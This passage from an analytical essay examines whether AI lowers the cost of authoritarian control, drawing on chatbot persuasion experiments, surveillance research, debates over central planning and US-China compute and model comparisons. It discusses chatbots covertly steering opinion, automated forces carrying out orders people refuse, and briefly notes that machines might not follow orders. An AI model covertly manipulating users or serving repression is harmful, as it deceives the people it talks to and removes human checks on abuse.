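The covert version had few chances to persuade people. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to steer people toward economics, 40 percent of the covert group never saw a mention of basic income. Those who did see one usually read a sentence or two in a conversation about something else. People who received more of these messages were no more persuaded than people who received fewer. Participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

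That last result deters companies in free countries, because their customers can leave, but an authoritarian government can ban the alternatives. It can also argue openly, and it could require such conversations in schools, workplaces or prisons. The 21-point result suggests that required conversations might be powerful, but Velez and colleagues measured it immediately after a conversation. In a side experiment, in which the chatbot praised social media, about 60 percent of the effect remained after three weeks. The participants had also volunteered for a study and had no reason to distrust the speaker, whereas people who know they are talking to the government may only pretend to agree.

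The experiment is therefore reassuring about hidden manipulation by a chatbot that people use for recipes and homework. But it provides little evidence about the effects of a lifetime with an AI teacher, an AI news service and an AI friend that all work for the state, and no experiment is likely to test those effects.

### Soldiers and officials who might refuse

A ruler can use surveillance to identify opponents, but it does not help if nobody will act on the information. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, ran one of the densest networks of informers in history. Yet when tens of thousands of people marched in Leipzig in October 1989, the security forces let them pass, and within weeks the Berlin Wall was open.

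Iran's AI cameras did not prevent an uprising in January 2026, when millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. The regime survived because it had enough men who were willing to shoot protesters. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, it used live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

AI could change political control most through machines that do this work, because such machines would carry out orders that people refuse, as Davidson and Amodei warn.

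Suppose a crackdown needs 1,000 officers to pass on an order, and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. On average ten will refuse, and the chance that all 1,000 obey is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If ten technicians ran an automated force instead, the chance that all ten would obey is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent.

However, each remaining refusal would matter more. An army can work around ten reluctant officers out of a thousand, but one technician with the right password might be able to switch off a whole force of machines. The machines might also not follow orders.

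So far, governments have used AI more to pick people out than to use force against them. Lavender, one of the six systems Sania and colleagues studied, has helped the Israeli army choose people to attack, but soldiers have carried out the attacks. Chinese police departments that buy face recognition hire fewer officers, but they still hire some. No government has yet put down a large uprising mainly with machines. That would require robots that can reliably control streets, enter buildings and guard prisoners, as well as software.

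Office work may be automated sooner, because current AI can already do much of a clerk's job. A ruler could have software issue fines, freeze bank accounts and cancel travel permits. This would remove many of the officials who might delay an order or warn its victims. In Henan, officials reportedly confined people to their homes by turning their health codes red, without sending police to their doors.

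### What surveillance does to trust and output

The security budget leaves out the damage that surveillance does to the rest of the economy. The best evidence for this damage comes from East Germany. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2020) compares regions where the Stasi had more informers per person with regions where it had fewer.

Regions with many informers might have been different to begin with, for example because they had more dissidents or more heavy industry. To separate the effect of spying from such differences, Lichter and colleagues compared places on either side of administrative borders, where living conditions were similar but the density of spying changed. They also used a second method based on how the Stasi organised its work.

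They found that heavier spying made people trust one another and public institutions less, and that the effect persisted after Germany reunified in 1990. Heavier spying also led to lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), an earlier version of the research, also found fewer patents per person and greater population loss during the 1990s and 2000s.

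This is probably because business depends on trust. Someone who expects a colleague to inform on them will be slower to share an idea, lend money or start a company with a partner. Shultz thought that repression discouraged this kind of initiative, and in this case the effect continued after the regime ended.

AI surveillance may do less of this damage, because cameras, unlike the Stasi's informers, give people no reason to suspect their friends, workmates or neighbours. If software replaced informers, trust between citizens might even recover. But people who think a machine reads everything may stop discussing unwelcome facts, such as a fault in their employer's product. Chinese companies became much more innovative during the same years in which surveillance there grew, but many other things changed too, so China's experience does not settle the matter.

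The possible saving is so small that modest economic damage could cancel it. If AI eliminated China's security budget but the fear it created reduced output by 2 percent, the country would be poorer. A dictator might accept that loss in return for safety. Like the rest of the economic handicap, the loss would matter mainly before superintelligence, while the regime still depends on frightened human engineers.

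### What would settle the matter

The clearest sign that AI had made political control cheap would be a regime spending a steadily smaller share of its output on police, censors and internal troops while remaining stable for a decade or more, including through a recession or a change of leader. Stability alone would prove little, since China's government was stable before it had much AI. A fall in spending would also be weak evidence by itself, because people might have become more content or the government might have moved the costs to another budget.

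Researchers could get useful evidence sooner by extending the work of Beraja and colleagues to the years after 2020. If prefectures with more police AI had fewer blank-paper protests in 2022 than similar prefectures with less, that would suggest the technology helps prevent unrest even in a national crisis. Researchers could also check whether those prefectures now spend less on security in total, and whether local companies have become more or less inventive outside face recognition.

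Repeating Yang's experiment with a current language model would show whether the authoritarian data problem is shrinking. If the model censored as accurately during a sudden crisis as in an ordinary week, without using any text from free countries, one of the main objections to the claim that AI makes political control cheap would no longer hold.

The loyalty of soldiers and officials is the hardest part to test, because only a crackdown would provide decisive evidence. Observers can still track how many armed personnel a regime keeps to use against its own citizens. A ruler who trusted machines to protect him could dismiss many of his guards, but none has yet done so.

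## Whether AI could make a centrally run economy productive

Some writers think that, well before superintelligence arrives, AI could make an authoritarian state's factories more efficient as well as its policing cheaper. AI would let the government run the economy from the centre as efficiently as markets run a free one. If they are right, the state's economic disadvantage would shrink while it still had to pay for its AI out of ordinary output.

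### Hayek's knowledge problem

The best-known objection to central planning comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy efficiently (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*). Hayek replied that no board could ever have that information. Much of it is knowledge of a particular place at a particular moment, which millions of people hold in small pieces and often cannot put into words.

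Hayek's example was tin. If a large tin mine floods, tin becomes scarce and its price rises. A cannery that can easily use glass jars switches to them, while an electronics company that needs tin for solder pays the higher price. Neither has to know about the flood, and nobody has to work out who needs tin most. A planner would have to ask every factory how much tin it could do without, and every manager would have a reason to exaggerate the factory's needs.

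Lange later argued that a computer could solve a planner's equations in less than half a second, according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*. In 1962 the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to run the Soviet economy, but the authorities balked at the cost. Even if they had built it, faster calculation would not have made the managers answer more honestly.

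It also would not have captured what people know but cannot explain. Cosmos Institute gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan, but could not list the signs. The institute concedes that driving was once a standard example of this kind of knowledge and that cars now drive themselves, but it argues that reading people is fundamentally different because it depends on years of shared social experience. This distinction is weak because a lender only needs to predict who will repay, and software already makes many such decisions without meeting the borrower.

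A harder problem is that some knowledge does not exist until somebody takes a risk. Before Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its market research consistently suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that could not record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched it anyway. Better analysis of those surveys would not have helped, because people did not know they wanted a Walkman until it existed. An AI planner could also try out new products, but it would need customers who were free to refuse them, and it would have to shut down its own failed ventures.

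Some people who build AI agree with Hayek. The AI company Thinking Machines wrote in July 2026 that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because productive knowledge is local, fleeting and private (cited in DBx 2026, on the blog Cafe Hayek).

### Harari's reversal

The historian Yuval Noah Harari had already made a bolder version of von Knebel's point that AI could handle the volume of data that overwhelmed Soviet planners. *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018) describes democracy as a way of processing data that spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, and dictatorship as one that concentrates them.

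Machine learning works better with more data, which favours concentrating data in one place. Harari argues that a government with complete records on a billion people would have much better algorithms than one that respected privacy and had partial records on a million. He adds that a government that ordered everyone to have their DNA sequenced and to share their medical data would gain an immense advantage in medical research. He concludes that authoritarian regimes' desire to put everything in one place, once their main handicap, "may become their decisive advantage in the 21st century".

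At about the same time, Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, similarly suggested that fast computers and large amounts of data would let central planning begin to challenge the market, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence is giving tyrants a brand new advantage*. Wright was more cautious, telling Axios that such systems would be expensive to run and that it was "still just a bet" that they would be cheap enough to compete. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) also took the possibility seriously, writing that AI may have fundamentally changed the situation even if Hayek was right about decentralisation.

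Harari's medical example is a good one, but a larger database helps much more with rare diseases than with common ones. If a disease affects one person in a million, a database of a million people contains about one patient and a database of a billion contains about a thousand, so only the larger one is useful. A million records already contain thousands of patients with a common disease, so the extra data add much less. Free countries can also pool medical records if patients agree.

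Medicine also avoids the problem of the managers who wanted more tin, because a DNA sample gives the same reading whatever its donor fears or hopes for. An official writing a harvest report may lose his job over the number, so his fears and hopes affect what he reports.

### How AI can repeat a ruler's mistakes

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) bases its answer to Harari on that difference, comparing governments to machines that learn from feedback. In a democracy, elections, newspapers and opposition parties show the government, however imperfectly, when a policy is failing. An authoritarian government suppresses most of these signals and relies on a few statistics, which its officials have reasons to falsify.

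After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting diseases. The system worked, but when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, local officials did not use it because they did not want to enter the data. They punished the doctor who first raised the alarm and kept telling Beijing there were no new cases until important local political meetings were over.

Small lies can compound as reports pass up through the government. Suppose a village overstates its harvest by 5 percent, and the county, the prefecture and the province each add another 5 percent. The central government's figure would then be 1.05^4, or about 1.22, times the actual harvest. An AI that learned from these reports would overestimate how much grain was available to feed cities.

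Farrell and colleagues expect machine learning to make such errors harder to notice. Software trained on arrest records sends more officers to neighbourhoods where police already make many arrests. The officers then make more arrests there, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. People harmed by this can protest or sue in a democracy, but in a dictatorship the officials may have the same bias as the software, and nobody outside the government can safely point it out. If censors also use software to remove every online complaint, the leaders lose one of their few remaining warnings.

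But AI could correct some of these errors. A central government can estimate harvests from satellite images, just as Martinez used night-time lights to check official growth figures, and software can compare a factory's reported output with its electricity use. Officials can still cheat, but they have to falsify several independent records. AI helps less when the ruler has chosen the wrong goal. A system designed to minimise infections will recommend lockdowns however much they damage the economy, unless somebody is allowed to say that the goal is wrong.

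The essay also has little evidence about economies. Farrell later admitted that its boldest arguments were claims about what is plausible. The best support he could cite was Yang's finding that fear spoils the data used to train censorship software, and that finding does not cover production.

Advisers can fail a ruler even when the data are good. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* describes a cycle, called *degenerate autocracy*, in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression protects a dictator for the moment but makes losing power later worse for him. He therefore chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, and they make more mistakes.

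A loyal and competent AI would break this cycle if the ruler listened to it, because he would no longer have to choose between the two qualities. Brilliant generals are dangerous to a dictator partly because they might want his job, and an AI aligned to him would not.

A planner could learn from foreign markets, just as censorship software improves with uncensored speech from abroad. One of Farrell's readers recalled an old joke in which communism conquers the world but the Soviets keep Finland capitalist to find out what things should cost. A regime surrounded by markets can copy their prices and products, so planning is easier than it would be if the regime already dominated the world.

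In his more recent work, Farrell treats AI mainly as a new way of organising what people already know. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* discusses it alongside markets and bureaucracies, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) rejects the idea that large models are developing into self-motivated agents. If he is right, a regime that silenced its people would also deprive its AI of knowledge it needs. But this conclusion weakens as AI systems learn to do original research, since they depend less on what people have written.

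### Smith's model of cheap information

In *A theory of information*, Noah Smith (2024) sets out a theory that he insists he does not believe. Under this theory, liberal democracy wins when information is hard to get, because it gathers more and better information than a closed society. But when information is easy to get, people in a free society waste more and more of their resources competing over it.

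Smith took the idea from two models of the stock market. In one, by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, facts about companies are expensive to find, so lowering that expense makes the market more efficient. In the other, by Jack Hirshleifer, the facts come out anyway, but whoever learns them first can make a large profit.

Suppose the government will publish a harvest report tomorrow, and a trader who knew its contents today could make $10 million. Eight traders each spend $1 million trying to find out. Together they spend $8 million to learn something that everyone would have known a day later, and the winner's profit comes from other traders' losses.

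Smith sees similar waste in American politics. New members of the House of Representatives are told to spend four hours a day raising money, much of which pays for messages that cancel out their opponents'. A dictatorship that bans this competition might leave its leaders more time to govern.

Farrell replies in *Dictators are plagued by information problems too* that China has wasteful contests of its own. For decades, party officials won promotion largely by reporting fast growth in the areas they ran. They therefore falsified statistics, blocked complaints that might embarrass them and fought officials in other provinces over valuable commodities. They also encouraged the construction of homes that few people wanted. These homes raised output in the year they were built, and the official had often moved on to a better job by the time the debts came due.

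The reply does not prove that the American contests are less harmful, which Farrell says only careful comparative research could establish. He accepts that the Chinese contests also produced real growth. Spending on American elections is well under a tenth of one percent of national output, even in a presidential year. So if Smith's mechanism matters, the damage must come mainly from finance, advertising and the lost attention of politicians. Nobody has shown that this damage is large enough to outweigh the benefits of open debate.

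### One AI in charge of everything

Chinese officials falsify figures for the sake of their own careers. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, posted in June 2019, Wei Dai begins by considering what would happen if the people who run an economy had no separate interests.

1. In many industries, larger producers are more efficient. For example, a company that sells twice as many cars can spread the cost of designing them over twice as many buyers.
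2. Companies nevertheless stop growing, because people with different aims are costly to coordinate. Managers hide bad news, departments fight over budgets, and supervisors have to check that others are working. These costs rise faster than the number of employees.
3. If copies of one AI did all the jobs, and all of them were aligned to the same person, most of these costs would disappear. A copy would have no reason to lie to another copy.
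4. Such a company could keep growing and could take over other industries.
5. If efficiency were all that mattered, it might be best for one AI to control everything. A state that put all its productive resources under such an AI could therefore out-compete states that refused.

A simple formula shows how much depends on step 3. Suppose a company has fixed costs of F a year, and that every additional employee makes each of the others c dollars a year more expensive to coordinate. With n employees, the cost per employee is roughly

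F / n + c × n

The first part falls as the company grows and the second part rises. Their sum is smallest when

n = √(F / c)

With fixed costs of $100 million and a coordination cost of $100, the best size for a company is 1,000 employees. If AI cut the coordination cost a hundredfold, to $1, the best size would grow only tenfold, to 10,000. For one AI to be the best manager of a whole country, coordination would have to cost almost nothing, or the savings from scale would have to be enormous.

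Wei Dai also points to a gain from merging monopolies. Suppose one company makes a part for $10 and charges $15 for it. A second company could use the part to earn $13, so it doesn't buy the part, and the economy misses out on a $3 gain. If one AI ran both companies, it would supply the part at cost, and the economy would get that $3.

The argument answers part of Hayek's objection. When the tin mine floods, the copy that runs the cannery reports truthfully that it can use glass, and the copy that runs the electronics factory does not exaggerate its need for solder. But households are still people with their own interests, and they may lie about how much medicine or housing they need if the truth would get them less.

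Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling for human-level AI that does what its operator wants, but raised another problem in the comment thread. He said the main trouble in the large companies where he had worked was that the plan was too large and complicated for anyone to follow, not that employees had the wrong aims. Copies of one AI might have the same trouble, because they would have different tasks and information.

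Wei Dai replied that the divisions of a giant company could run almost like separate businesses, each with its own profits and losses, and the centre could step in only where it could help. Shah worried that each division would become a monopoly, with no competitor to compare it with or to replace it if it did badly. He guessed that this effect was small, and by the end he agreed that conflicting aims were probably the larger problem. Wei Dai remained somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had told him that even people with identical values can coordinate badly.

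### Which countries would centralise first

Shah and Wei Dai disagreed more about politics. Shah thought antitrust laws would continue to stop companies in democracies from taking over the economy, because he saw no strong reason for that to change. He worried more about a government that controlled the AI and no longer answered to voters.

Wei Dai expected authoritarian countries to centralize their economies first, since their governments would "naturally gravitate towards more centralization". Countries with weak antitrust laws might also centralize as companies merged. Other countries would then feel pressure to follow. He noted that many people in the West wanted to adopt central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake the West's. He admitted that the example was also a reason for caution about predicting the future from theory, as he was doing.

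Shah asked what would make the pressure work, since inefficient countries, unlike inefficient companies, do not go out of business. He accepted that the threat of war would force countries to copy a more efficient rival, but without that threat he saw little reason for voters to give up control for faster growth. Wei Dai answered that countries also compete for prestige and diplomatic power, and that those that held out would steadily lose influence.

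An authoritarian regime might be more willing to let AI run its economy, since no parliament or court would stop it from nationalising everything. But the party officials who now control state companies would lose their jobs and their favours, and the ruler would be staking the whole economy on one system's obedience. The efficiency argument leaves out these reasons for the ruler to hesitate.

A free society might not lose much by refusing, either. It could let several very large companies, each run by its own AI, compete. Suppose a single company running a whole industry would spend 2 percent of the industry's output on fixed costs. Five companies would together spend 10 percent, so competition would cost 8 percent of output. In an economy that doubled every year, that would be a delay of about six weeks. The loss would be larger if a single AI also invented things faster.

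An economy run by copies of one AI system might invent new things more slowly. A later reply to Wei Dai raises the possibility that many specialised systems would do better, partly because uniformity could make an economy less creative. A single system also fails everywhere at once. Suppose 100 companies each use a different AI, and each AI has a 1 percent chance of failing disastrously in any year. On average, one company fails each year and the other 99 carry on. If all 100 use the same AI, there is a 1 percent chance each year that they all fail together. The average loss is the same, but a country can survive losing one company every year much more easily than losing all of them once. Dictatorships already have unusually wide swings between growth and disaster, and relying on a single AI would widen them.

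A more basic point in the same reply is that if many countries had equally good AI, they could all learn that a single system was best and adopt one. Economies of scale would then help a country dominate only if it also had much better AI than its rivals, and its dominance would come mostly from the better AI.

### When central ownership pays

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turned the dispute into a formal model with a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Each manager decides how hard to work at learning what the neighbourhood likes, and no contract can specify that effort in advance. The question is whether the headquarters or the managers should own the cafés.

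In this model of Hayek's argument, the managers should own the cafés if they cannot pass on their local knowledge. A manager who owns her café can earn something from her knowledge even if she falls out with headquarters, so she works harder to acquire it.

AI weakens the argument against central planning in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into data that a head office can use, for example by learning from till receipts and recordings of skilled workers. It can also process far more information than the staff of any head office could.

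Once knowledge can travel, the choice depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. The autonomy share α is the part of the value of her effort that she could obtain without headquarters. The model splits the proceeds according to what each party adds, averaged over every order in which the parties could join. That gives the coordinated value a weight of one sixth and the manager's independent value a weight of one half, so central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

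λ / 6 > 1 / 6 + α / 2

which is the same as

λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could obtain 30 percent of the value on her own, central ownership is sure to be better once coordination makes her effort at least 1.9 times as valuable.

With N cafés and a headquarters that can keep track of only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

Suppose a chain has 100 cafés and α is again 30 percent. If headquarters can keep track of only 20 cafés, central control is worthwhile only if coordination makes effort more than 6.5 times as valuable. That threshold falls to 2.6 if headquarters can keep track of 50 cafés, and to 1.3 if it can keep track of all 100. More processing power alone can therefore make central control worthwhile where it wasn't before.

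American retailing seems to have moved in this direction before modern AI. In the 1980s, a computer at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies sent shops instructions on when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each one would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent. Many other things changed over those decades, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies that link such concentration to spending on information technology.

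Walmart is a poor analogy for a planned country, though, because it buys at market prices, its customers can go elsewhere, and it would go bankrupt if it planned badly enough. The formal model also leaves out market exchange, because its two café managers cannot make deals with each other without headquarters. It compares two ways to organise a chain, so it cannot show whether one owner should replace a whole market. It also assumes that the parties choose the arrangement together to get the most value, whereas a dictator may centralise to keep control, even at a loss.

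In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb also doubts that conclusions about companies apply to command economies. He points out that headquarters departments such as marketing and supply hold much unwritten knowledge. AI could give that knowledge to the manager of a chain café, who might then leave the chain, because one person with good AI could do the work of several departments. Such independence depends on how widely available the best AI is, and a dictator who feared independent businesses could restrict access. It is therefore more likely in a free society, which might become more productive by making AI widely available, even if a regime also became more productive by concentrating it.

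Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions may still be better than central ones during periods of turbulence and innovation, and when situations are so rare that there is little data to learn from. Both conditions would hold in the years before superintelligence, when the technology would be changing fastest and nobody would have experience of what came next.

### Which obstacles AI removes

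Planners fail for several reasons, and a faster computer deals with only some of them.

| Obstacle | Kind | What AI could do before superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Working out a consistent plan from known facts | Computational | Nearly solve it |
| Collecting facts about stock, sales and traffic | Mostly computational | Help a great deal where there are sensors |
| Using skills that people cannot explain | Partly computational | Help more as software learns from recordings of people at work |
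| Officials who falsify reports | Incentive | Catch some of them, or replace them |
| Workers and managers who gain nothing from extra effort | Incentive | Help little until machines do the work |
| Advisers who are afraid to correct the ruler | Incentive | Help only if the ruler lets the AI contradict him |
| Finding out which new products people want | Discovery | Suggest many, but somebody must still sell them and drop the failures |

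AI mainly helps with the computational obstacles to central planning, which matter least to China because its rulers gave up detailed planning decades ago and let prices allocate most goods. Planning therefore doesn't explain most of the 5 to 20 percent of output that authoritarian rule seems to take away. More likely causes are poor schools, investors' fear of the state and mistakes that nobody dares to correct. Better planning would do little to fix these problems, and a ruler who abolished markets to adopt it might lose more than he gained.

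AI would reduce the incentive problems of central planning most where it replaces people instead of advising them. That requires systems that can do nearly every job in an office or factory, which would arrive late in the period before superintelligence, if they arrive before it at all. Until then, an AI planner would depend on human officials for much of its information and for carrying out its instructions. Central planning's handicap would probably shrink during the race to superintelligence, but much of it would remain.

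A government could test the idea without risking the whole economy. It could put one of several competing state companies under AI management and leave the others unchanged. If the AI-run company outperformed the others and also began to beat private rivals without subsidies or special favours, that would be much better evidence than either Harari or his critics have offered.

Correcting the ruler would remain difficult even then, because people still have to build and train his AI. An engineer whose system reports that the ruler's favourite dam is a waste of money may be blamed for the answer. It is safer to train the system to endorse the dam, so the regime may still end up with an AI that gives the ruler the answers he wants, even if its engineers know how to build an accurate one.

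## Whether a poorer regime could reach superintelligence first

Better planning will probably not make up a regime's lost output before superintelligence arrives, so a poorer regime would have to compete with a smaller economy. It could still win by spending a larger share of its output on AI, or by getting much of the technology without paying to develop it.

### The arithmetic of effort

Suppose a free society with output Y_F spends a share s_F of it on AI. A regime with output Y_A, which pays c times as much for each unit of computing, can match it by spending the share

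s_A = s_F × (Y_F / Y_A) × c

If a free society has an economy of 100 and spends 2 percent of it on AI, a regime with an economy of 60 must spend 3.3 percent to match it. If the regime's chips cost three times as much per unit of computing, it must spend 10 percent. A regime with an economy of 20 and the same chips would have to spend 30 percent.

The real numbers are close to these. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. About 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States, according to its *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026). If spending is divided the same way, the United States spends about $720 billion a year, or 2.3 percent of its 2026 output. To match that, China would need to spend 3.5 percent of its own output, at market exchange rates and American chip prices.

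But China can't count on American chips. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in September 2026 that Huawei's newest AI chip does about 3.4 times less arithmetic per dollar than Nvidia's, assuming the Huawei chip costs $20,000. At that disadvantage, China would need to spend almost 12 percent of its economic output. The true figure is probably lower, because buildings, power and engineers cost less in China. Memory speed also matters more than arithmetic for some work, and the two companies' chips offer about the same memory speed per dollar.

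The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4 percent of American output in their peak years, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Soviet Union spent 14 percent or more of its output on its military, so a dictatorship can sustain a burden of 12 percent for a long time, though the Soviet economy weakened under its burden.

Step 2, in which the ruler spends heavily on AI for years, gives a regime less of an advantage than it seems to. American companies already spend a share of national output on AI almost six times as large as the share that went to Apollo, and no government ordered them to. The Next Web (2026), using Stanford University's AI Index, reported in April that private AI investment in the United States was 23 times China's. That comparison leaves out Chinese state support. In November, an investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee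 (2026) and a second congressional committee found that the Chinese state supports AI developers through investment funds, state-owned shareholders and cheap compute. Even so, there is no sign yet of a Chinese effort on the scale of the Soviet military's. Epoch estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

### Chips that money cannot buy

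The formula assumes someone will sell the regime as many chips as it can afford. American export controls restrict what Nvidia can sell to China. They also keep Chinese manufacturers from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. As a result, Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's can. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep an AI processor busy.

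Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output equals about 880,000 H100s (a 2022 Nvidia chip used as a common unit), less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, that share could stay near 1 percent through 2028. These figures compare rated performance, and Huawei probably does worse in practice because its software is less mature.

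Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips and cost about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026. It has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Foreign chips have filled part of the gap. Epoch estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, though the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records are also consistent with smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which the older controls allowed.

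In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved against such renting. Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, usually makes a major release every six months. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Looser American export controls could matter even more in the other direction. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million H200s, a later Nvidia chip, in 2026 would give the country more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. The shortage therefore depends on decisions in Washington, and a Chinese ruler can lobby, bargain and wait for a friendlier president.

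Together, these sources gave China about 10 percent of the compute added since 2022, according to Epoch's October 2026 count. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautioned in February that the data on Chinese systems are a lower bound, because China reveals little about its computing infrastructure. Countries other than the United States and China share the remaining 18 percent, so no other authoritarian state is close to building a leading system by itself. A dictator who took power in the United States would inherit its 72 percent and face none of these obstacles.

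A ruler could also concentrate the country's compute in a single project. In May 2026 Epoch pointed out that the leading AI laboratories use only part of the world's AI compute. A project that used every chip in China would have as much compute as an American laboratory with a seventh of America's total. This would be the clearest example of directable output, but China does not currently work that way. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, attributes its strength to dozens of capable companies that take turns in the lead. The opportunity may also shrink, since Epoch expects that the top laboratories could take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years.

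### Electricity and talent

China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2024. Cheap power lets it run inefficient chips, and its government can approve a power station without years of hearings. So far this advantage has made little difference, because the supply of chips limits how large a site China can build. The computers at the Horinger site draw 170 megawatts, a trivial load for the Chinese grid. Electricity would matter more if Chinese chip production caught up around 2030 while American companies struggled to connect new data centres to the grid.

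Talent is harder to compare. Stanford HAI (2026) counted 50 notable AI models from American organisations in 2025 and 30 from Chinese ones. China leads in AI publications and patents (Fortune, 2026), but those totals measure only quantity. Better evidence of Chinese talent is that Chinese engineers have built competitive models with much less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

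### How far Chinese models trail

Testers usually express the gap as the number of months since an American model reached the level of the best Chinese one. The most useful tests come from Epoch AI, from the American government's centre for testing AI models (CAISI, 2026) and from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026). Several of these tests cover open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. Anyone can run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the numbers that make it up.

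| Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | General ability since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 against American models (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Open-weight against closed models since January (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (CAISI) | About 6 months |
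| July 2026 | Open-weight models on hacking tasks (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |

Some widely quoted figures make the gap between American and Chinese models look smaller than it is. On Arena, where people compare the answers of two unnamed models, the best American model scored 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese one scored 1,464. News reports called this a 2.7 percent gap, but that percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. By the usual formula, a 39-point difference means people prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. Most questions people ask on Arena are also easy enough for both models to answer well.

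The gap between Chinese and American models is wider on harder tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American testers gave the model 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and asked it to write attacks on them. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

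Rankings also change quickly. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September. In late October its successor ranked fourth, three points behind the best American model, according to Park Jong-jin (2026) in the South Korean newspaper ETNews.

The House committees concluded in November that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in hacking ability. Their main example was a new model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). An American developer reported in September that the model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months. The example also shows that American companies hold back some of their best models, so comparisons between released models can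 understate their lead.

The trend may have turned since then. American companies have made their models harder to copy, just as the Commerce Department restricted rented chips. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is late as a result, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects the gap could reach nine months.

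### How a follower keeps up without equal spending

Chinese models trail American ones by four to eight months, a much smaller gap than compute alone would predict. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a country with a seventh of America's compute has about as much as America had two years earlier. If it had only Huawei's output, which is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, it would be about three and a half years behind. Chinese developers must therefore be making up well over a year in other ways.

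Open publication is the cheapest of these ways. Anyone can read a paper that describes a better training method and use the method without repeating the failed experiments behind it. Chinese companies also publish most of their models, so an improvement at one soon reaches the others. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that this openness keeps China near the frontier despite its shortage of compute. By March 2026, other developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. But Americans can read the same papers, so a regime that wanted to pull ahead would have to stop publishing and give up the benefits of openness.

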